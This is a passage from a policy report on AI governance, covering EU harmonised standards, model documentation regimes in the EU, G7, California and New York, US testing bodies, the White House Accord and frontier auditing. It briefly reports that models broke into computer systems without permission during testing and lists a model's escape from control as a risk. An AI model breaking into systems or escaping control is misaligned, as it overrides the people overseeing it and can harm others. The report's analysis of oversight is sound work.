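- other standards
- a technical solution of its own

A provider that chooses either of the last two must document evidence that its approach meets the requirement. Senior managers assign responsibility for the system, and someone in one specific role must approve the risk controls. The provider also needs procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, later changes to the product, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It documents all this for auditors in an official EU language.

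For Heron Hire, the company might record how it checks its training data and who can stop a release. If the company later found that the tool marked down applicants over fifty, it would have to look for the cause and check whether its other products had the same fault. An annex advises companies to consult the people a system may affect, starting before design begins.

Under EN 18286, the provider sets its own quality objectives, though they must be verifiable. The standard's requirements are therefore mostly about process. The draft refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for methods of testing accuracy.

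### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the two systems, although citing the ISO standard could have saved the EU time.

ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. Suppose Heron Hire wrongly rejects one in fifty qualified applicants with a disability. If it follows ISO/IEC 42001, it must consider the effect on those applicants but can weigh that effect against its own goals. The quality system that the Act requires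 is meant to prevent that kind of harm. The draft therefore defines quality as compliance with regulation and leaves out customers' expectations, which ISO's general quality standard includes.

Even so, the two texts have a lot in common. The European draft marks several passages as adapted from 42001 and one as identical to it, and an annex matches the clauses of the two documents. The compliance strategy has no counterpart in 42001, so a company with a 42001 certificate would have to add one. The company would already have done some of the work, but its certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

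### The other drafts

EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with most of Article 17 and with the Act's rules on monitoring after sale. It gives none for accuracy, data quality or human oversight, which other standards cover. Those standards were all still drafts when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026.

| Subject | Document | Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
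| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10, through the dataset standard | Draft in July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Article 12 | Draft edition issued in Slovenia, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | Draft edition issued in Slovenia, July 2026 |

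National bodies issue draft editions for public comment in their countries. The Slovenian editions of iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) are dated 1 July 2026. The scope of the drafts has also been shifting. In October 2025 prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the title of the Slovenian edition includes only logging. The other two subjects have presumably moved to separate documents.

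The standards depend on one another, so one late draft can delay several others. A provider gets the full benefit of EN 18286 only if its risk management also complies with Article 9, which prEN 18228 covers. The dataset standard relies on the bias standard for part of Article 10. Until these texts appear, a company has to devise its own methods and justify them with evidence. The Commission could fill the gaps with common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

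The cybersecurity draft is the most relevant to red-teaming because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model, and that resistance has to be tested. But a frontier model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, so these standards do not apply to Heron if its developer sells only the bare model. A Code of Practice covers general-purpose models instead, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

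### Who would use the standards outside Europe

A company in Toronto that sells Heron Hire only in Canada can ignore EN 18286. If it starts selling in Germany, it has the same duties under the Act as a German company. CEN-CENELEC's draft is written for providers anywhere and mentions those outside the EU that want to enter its market. The Toronto company could comply another way, but it would have to convince German inspectors that its method was good enough. A small company with no reputation in Europe has the most to gain from using a standard the inspectors already know.

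Other foreign companies would encounter the standards through their customers. If the Toronto company supplies only the part of a hiring tool that reads CVs, the German company that sells the tool must have procedures for its suppliers and may well copy the standard's requirements into the Toronto company's contract.

Developers are more likely to follow European standards for products they sell elsewhere if maintaining two versions is difficult. Heron Hire could keep extra logs only for its German customers. Rebuilding its training data to meet European rules on quality and bias would be expensive, and once the company had done that for Germany, it would have little reason to sell an older model in Canada. The dataset and bias standards may therefore have more effect outside Europe than the logging standard.

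CEN's members include standards bodies from outside the EU, such as Britain's BSI. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) introduced the standard to British organisations within two weeks of its adoption. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity under British law, but British exporters can get the text and advice in the UK.

### Sharing texts with ISO and IEC

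CEN has an agreement with ISO, known as the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC has a similar one with IEC. The European Files describes both agreements as long-standing. The agreements let the European bodies refer to an international standard or adopt it in full. European experts can also propose changes while the international committee is still drafting the standard, which is easier than reconciling two finished texts.

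The standards programme for the AI Act includes two shared texts, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating systems that process language. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the logging standard unchanged, a developer in Singapore who follows the international edition will keep the same logs as one in Germany who follows the European edition. However, a developer gets the presumption of conformity only by following the European edition, and only if the Commission has cited it.

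The draft of EN 18286 describes eleven documents, including itself, and nine of them are European. Yet many of the draft's definitions come from ISO and IEC. For example, it takes "test procedure" from the software-testing series on which SC 42 based its overview of AI testing. According to the European Commission, European bodies prefer international standards and write their own where these do not fit the Act. So far, European and international standards overlap most in vocabulary and technical methods, and least in defining which harms matter.

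In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. ISO and its members may therefore lose sales on each text they share with Europe, which could make further sharing harder.

### The dispute over openness

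Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 about how JTC 21 works to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and the group argues that the public should therefore be able to see who writes standards and how. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and working documents and to disclose its experts' employers and its consultants' clients. It also wanted a more balanced membership, alleging that a few large companies dominate the committee.

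The European Commission had already defended the system in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that a standard has no legal effect before it is cited, so the ruling on public access does not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also rejected using its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules for standard-setting, arguing that they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

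That last argument is a good one against banning industry experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. JTC 21 could publish a list of employers without excluding anyone.

The evidence on industry dominance is poor. In a March 2025 survey, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. But only members can access the results, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients. A head count also does not show who does most of the drafting. Businesses are not a single bloc either, since an association of small firms chairs the working group that hosted the work on EN 18286.

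Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission for the minutes of one working group and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission answered that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Yet five officials in the responsible unit can open JTC 21's online folders. Outsiders have to rely on the enquiry, which comes after the main choices have been made, or on the newsletter that the trade union confederation coordinates.

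The Ombudswoman, Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025 (Anjinho, 2025). In a letter of April 2026, she observed that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The Commission's legal argument is therefore plausible but untested.

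In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request two days later.

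The Ombudswoman cannot force the Commission to act. The Commission regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as their own business, but it has considerable influence over the two bodies because it requests standards, gives grants for the work and decides which standards to cite.

Parliament and the Council could also write rules on openness into law. In autumn 2026 the Commission sent them a proposal for a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. But the small-business association SMEUnited, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), warns that the proposal could reduce small businesses' part in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

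## Model documentation in the G7, the EU and US states

Heron's developer has to document the model even though the European standards for high-risk systems do not apply to Heron itself. The EU requires documentation from companies that sell general-purpose models, and requires more from companies at the frontier. California and New York have passed their own reporting laws, and the G7 countries run a voluntary scheme.

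Frontier developers were publishing system cards before any of these rules existed. The practice grew out of "model cards", one- to two-page summaries that researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2019. A card for a frontier model can now run past a hundred pages. The cards follow no fixed template, so one company may report five biology tests and another only two, and a reader cannot tell whether the second company ran the other three.

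| | Hiroshima framework (G7) | EU Model Documentation Form | EU Model Report | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Volunteers that develop or use advanced AI | Signatories of the EU Code with a general-purpose model | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, on request; companies that build on the model | The AI Office | The public; state agencies for some reports |
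| When | Every year | Ready at release, then kept up to date | By release, then usually every six months | By release; some summaries every three months |
| What is public | Everything | Nothing, unless the company chooses | A summary, where needed | The release report, with redactions |
| Tests and red-teaming | A description of practice | Very little | Results, methods and samples | Summaries of risk assessments |
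| Penalty | Removal from a list | Fines under the AI Act | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeats in New York |

### The Hiroshima framework

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and by the end of that year they had a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions about each developer as a whole, on subjects from risk management to labelling AI-generated content.

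The first section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* told organisations to describe how they test a system before moving it beyond development, for example by red-teaming. They could answer with a paragraph that contained no numbers.

Participants file every year, answer all the questions and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. An organisation that files late, or whose conduct does not match its report, may lose its place on the OECD's list of participants.

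Version 2.0 came out in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it distinguishes between model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to it.

### The EU's two documents

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers of general-purpose models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that declined to sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

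Companies keep a completed Model Documentation Form on file. The form follows an annex to the Act and covers the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use, among other things. Each item is labelled with who may see it. Companies that build products on the model receive the items meant for them and can ask for more information, which they should normally get within 14 days. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must explain why it needs an item before receiving it. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* encourages companies to consider publishing some of the form. Companies must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

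The Model Report is far more demanding, but it applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

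For each test that bears on a serious risk, the company must report the result and explain how it ran the test, scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also describe the access and resources that its own testers and any outside evaluators had, and if it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that decision. These requirements also apply to red-teaming, which the Code treats as a kind of model evaluation.

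These rules would have exposed several of the problems in the Network's joint exercises. Five random transcripts would not always reveal a misnamed file or a judge that accepts any answer containing a warning, but the AI Office can start with them and ask for more.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. It must then update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information and recall models, according to the Future of Life Institute's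 *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its law to resemble California's, and the two require nearly the same release report. Congress could still override both laws.

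The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires more documentation from larger developers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts when it releases one, including the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it sets risk thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them. The act does not specifically require red-teaming or any other named method.

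Some reports stay confidential. In New York, large developers must send a state office a summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule, of the risks from using their own models internally. California imposes a similar duty. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which proposes a standard template for such reports, warns that without them regulators may remain unaware of the gap between a company's internal and public models.

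New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing seems to risk little. A large developer can also be penalised for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less there. The largest possible EU fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

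The laws also differ on which events a company must report. Suppose thieves copy Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt. The EU Code gives the developer five days to report this serious cybersecurity breach. In New York, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If someone died as a result, the developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California.

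### One system card under four sets of rules

Suppose Heron's developer has signed the EU Code, files a Hiroshima report, earns more than $500 million a year and trained Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer publishes a system card on the day of release. The table shows which regimes call for each item in the card. "Optional" means the developer could use the item as an example in its Hiroshima report, which describes the whole organisation.

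| Item in Heron's system card | Hiroshima | EU form | EU Model Report | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release date and types of output | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score of 62 per cent on the virus questions | Optional | No | Yes | Yes, in summary |
| Part played by outside testers | Optional | No | Yes | Yes |
| How testers prompted Heron and marked its answers | Optional | No | Yes | No |
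| Energy used in training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chart comparing Heron's coding scores with a rival's | No | No | No | No |

The system card would meet the requirements of both US states, because New York accepts a system card that contains the required information and California's law has a matching provision. It would not be enough for the EU, because the Model Report also needs the random samples and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and few companies would publish either.

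It therefore makes sense for a company to write the Model Report first and shorten it for other readers. This gives the EU some influence over what Americans read, since a company that has already described its elicitation methods for the AI Office can publish them with little extra work, though it can also choose not to.

The regimes would still define serious risk differently. New York's law covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, if they result from weapons of mass destruction, crimes by a poorly supervised model or a model's escape from control. The EU lists similar risks and adds the manipulation of large populations. If Heron were exceptionally good at changing voters' minds, its developer would have to assess that risk for the EU but not for New York.

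None of the regimes explicitly requires companies to report the details that would make red-teaming results comparable, such as the number of attempts per prompt and the rule for stopping. The requirement that the Model Report explain how the company ran each test ought to cover them, but a company could reasonably read it more narrowly. The Code is new enough that people are still working out what it means. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study on how to interpret one of the Code's commitments.

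### How good the reports are

By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 60 Hiroshima reports, with 25 from the first round and 35 published since October 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, because 16 had filed in both rounds. Participants range from OpenAI and Microsoft to a Korean preparatory school, and none is Chinese. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 had done so. Nine organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without filing again, and the OECD still listed their old reports.

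*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the first round. It draws on 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed, filed or might use the reports. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Many companies did not separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

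Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the companies with the most to report sometimes reported the least. Some large developers gave short answers and linked to their own policies and system cards, which they can change at any time. This was partly because many of the questions amounted to "does your organisation do this?", and a company could answer just "yes". The new version deals with the confusion over roles but not with verification, and *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) still describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

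Saeri and colleagues looked beyond AI developers in their own study, which covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They gathered 539 public documents and used a language model to find passages about any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. Of the top 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk, and the estimate for the top 1,000 is 62 per cent. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent mentioned discrimination and 15 per cent mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample excludes unlisted companies, which at the time included several leading developers, so the 15 per cent figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. Companies may also manage risks they don't write about.

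The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on how much they disclose, is more relevant to frontier models. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, by tairc, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The 2025 edition added harder questions and new companies, so the drop overstates how much any one developer changed. Still, an average of 40 is low given that companies were mostly free to choose what they published.

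Rules can close some of these gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) scored laws, national guidance and company policies on whether they called for certain facts about an evaluation. These documents covered evaluators' access and resources in only 2 of 21 instances. The study used the third draft of the EU Code. The final version does require this information, but in the Model Report, which the public does not see.

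### A common format that computers can read

If every regime covers some of the same facts, developers could record each fact once, in a standard file, and let each regulator extract what it needs. Wasi and colleagues call for a machine-readable label, a "risk manifest", that would work this way. Their short example describes an imaginary system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It contains two fairness scores, the carbon emissions from training, a warning that nobody has validated the system for children, and the system's risk category under EU law. The fuller design adds known vulnerabilities and a crosswalk table of matching legal requirements.

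AI manifests are modelled on the "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components that lets customers check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. The US government began to require these lists from its suppliers, and their use then spread without a treaty. AI manifests could spread the same way if a few large buyers insisted on them.

A useful entry for Heron would record the test conditions alongside its score of 62 per cent. A regulator in Singapore could then use a program to compare the entry with a German one and find that the Germans had allowed ten attempts instead of one. This would have spared the Network's institutes some of their weekly meetings, though they would still have had to decide which setting was right. The example from Wasi and colleagues also has no field for dangerous capabilities, so somebody, perhaps an international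 standard-setter, would first have to settle what those fields should be.

One objection to uniform forms is that they invite box-ticking. A company can complete every field with the most flattering figure it can defend, which Wasi and colleagues call "compliance theater". Developers will also train for a particular score once buyers compare models by it. Wasi and colleagues concede that a digital signature proves only that nobody has altered a number since the company signed it, so the test behind the number could still have been lenient.

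The proposed remedies would have companies explain why they chose each measure, outside auditors rerun tests on the same data, and certifiers withdraw certificates when a product performs worse in use than documented. The second remedy matters most but is also the most demanding, because auditors need access to the model and the test questions. The others rely largely on what companies choose to reveal.

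The Hiroshima reports suggest that free-text answers don't prevent box-ticking either. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, and open questions let companies answer in generalities. Bogen and colleagues want a mixture of structured and open questions, some quantitative measures, and a note of which parts an independent auditor has checked. Companies may resist such changes. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed companies about the first round, and some objected to any ranking of the reports.

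Climate reporting suggests that disclosure rules can change what companies do. Companies first disclosed their emissions in whatever form they liked, then through a common framework, and in some countries by law. When Britain made listed companies include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions can be measured in tonnes, while AI developers have no such unit for the risk of a biological attack, and a common reporting form would not give them one.

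### What to keep secret

Working jailbreaks are the clearest case for secrecy, but other test details can do harm too. A full set of questions on how to make a virus more infectious is partly a guide to the subject, and even a list of what the red team failed to break could help an attacker avoid wasted effort. In its safety framework, Microsoft promises to publish evaluation results while taking care "to minimize information hazards". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage under the heading of transparency.

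The company decides which information is hazardous to disclose, and it has other reasons to withhold information. New York allows redactions to protect public safety, national security and cybersecurity, but also trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to file that text with anyone.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises this problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Developers would write their own safety frameworks, report on them and choose what to leave out, under exemptions that Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends a fixed list of contents, an official place to file reports, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and an unredacted copy for a regulator.

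The EU's Model Report already works much like this, since the AI Office gets the full text and the public gets a summary. The need to keep jailbreaks secret justifies leaving them out of a system card, but not withholding them from a regulator that can store them safely.

Confidential filing prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes, and it gathers every frontier developer's most dangerous test results in one place, which is an attractive target for spies. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports. When the Code came out, its lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay them more than officials usually earn. Other governments do not automatically see the reports, so a regulator in Singapore that wanted Heron's full results would still have to ask the developer.

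## National rules in the United States and China

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither country has a general AI law like the EU's. The US government tests frontier models only if their developers agree, while a Chinese company must go through a government review before it offers a chatbot to the public. American testers mainly check whether a model can help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, while Chinese reviewers mainly check for forbidden content.

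### From safety institute to "Super Intelligence"

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

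CAISI's work changed less than the tone did. It continued to test models under voluntary agreements and write guidelines, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. NIST announced that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after renegotiating its older ones.

Since autumn 2026 the centre has officially been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". An executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to make that substitution in everything except statutes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order defines SI by the existing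 legal definition of AI, so the two terms have the same scope.

The order makes it a little harder to agree even on a shared vocabulary. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" (SI) usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds, but for US agencies the term now includes ordinary spam filters. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a full circle, although Biden's order required developers to report their test results. The government has not published the rules of the new review. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), it reportedly lasts 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment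 and even the developer's staff have limited access. Heron's developer could therefore lose the use of its best model for research for a month, a more serious restraint than most voluntary schemes impose.

Companies that release their models' weights do not know whether they can take part in the review, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. If Heron passed the review, foreign regulators, such as those in Singapore, could not tell what it had been tested for or how well it had to perform.

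The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models, and members of Congress were asking why.

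Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, but institutes in other countries can rely on American results only if they can read them, so the halt in publication probably does more immediate harm to harmonisation than the change in reporting lines.

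The centre still publishes guidance on method. In November 2026 it released a draft on measuring "uplift", how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan a cyberattack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. The Network left uplift studies out of its July guidance, so the American draft could become the starting point for other countries, as NIST's draft on benchmarks did.

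Measuring uplift is expensive because it requires human participants. If 40 novices plan a laboratory procedure with Heron's help and 40 others use only a search engine, and 18 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points. But the margin of error is also about 20 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to about 40. Halving that margin would take about 320 participants in total. Two countries could easily run the same study and reach opposite conclusions by chance.

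### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the order on terminology, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control described in the two-page accord. The accord had no dates. On 3 December, the White House published the dates that the companies had agreed on with the government's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

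| Layer | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
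| Board committee | Receiving reports from the other three and overseeing repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer also covers models that break into computer systems without permission. In the months before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that this had happened during testing.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply. Each company also sets its own standards, so Heron's developer could promise to test for help with viruses once a year while a rival promised to do it before every release, and both could get a clean report. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

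The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body to do this. If those meetings produce a common minimum, six companies will have chosen its level themselves and harmonised their controls faster than any committee of governments has.

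The audits could still be useful abroad. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which expects them to use outside evaluators or justify not doing so, and one thorough examination would cost them less than two.

### What an outside auditor would check

A financial auditor works from established accounting rules. Nothing so settled exists for frontier AI, and the most detailed proposal is that of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practice with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

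- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, for example a model that pursues the wrong goal
- theft of the model or of users' data
- social harms that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI

The accord's controls clearly cover the first two. An auditor hired under the accord might never look at the fourth.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. An auditor who tests only the public version of Heron would miss a more capable version that the company's engineers use every day with the filters off. The auditor would also need to examine training processes, read records of how the company allocates computing power and minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff.

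Audits differ in depth, so the proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can trust a conclusion. For example, Heron's developer might claim that its filters stop 99 per cent of requests for help with dangerous viruses. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors might test the filters but rely on the company's assurance that customers get the same version. At the second, they would have more confidential information, so they might check that assurance against deployment records and find out who can switch the filters off. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception, such as a special version of Heron prepared for the audit.

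Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so even an excellent audit in 2027 could not rule out that a determined company had fooled the auditor. It is unclear whether the accord's audits will reach even the second level, since neither the four layers nor the December dates specify a level.

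An audit can also go out of date within days. If Heron's developer updates the model every fortnight, a yearly audit covers one version in 26. Under this proposal, findings should therefore come with conditions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance would alternate with quick reviews after a release or an incident, and software would monitor for changes in between.

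A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, much as banks under Basel II could choose the lower of two defensible estimates. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer. They also want a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that might sell such audits, including the testing company UL Solutions. This is a reason to give less weight to their enthusiasm for an audit market, but it hardly affects the argument for supervising one.

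An accreditation scheme for AI auditors would also help harmonisation. Without one, a German regulator who received an American audit of Heron would have to investigate the auditor before relying on the audit.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not turned any of this into law. The bills differ over who may test a model, whether the government can stop its release, and what happens to state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

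The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government would run the programme itself, so licensing private evaluators would matter little. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, but a model that did badly could still be released unless Congress later gave the department more power. The bill does not override state law.

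Anthropic has circulated a much milder draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove with an uplift study that has a 20-point margin of error. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part because the wording was too loose.

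The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is at the other extreme. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their precursors, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It would make release tests for such systems largely irrelevant.

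Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and in December 2025 he asked his advisers to draft a recommendation. The White House (2026) has since put forward a National Policy Framework, which remains a proposal. Overriding the state laws would simplify compliance for developers, but by less than they sometimes suggest, because New York and California already require nearly the same release report. It would also remove the only binding American rules on frontier documentation. If the federal replacement were weaker than the state laws, American rules would become more uniform but differ more from the EU's.

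Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to start again.

### China's tests for generative AI

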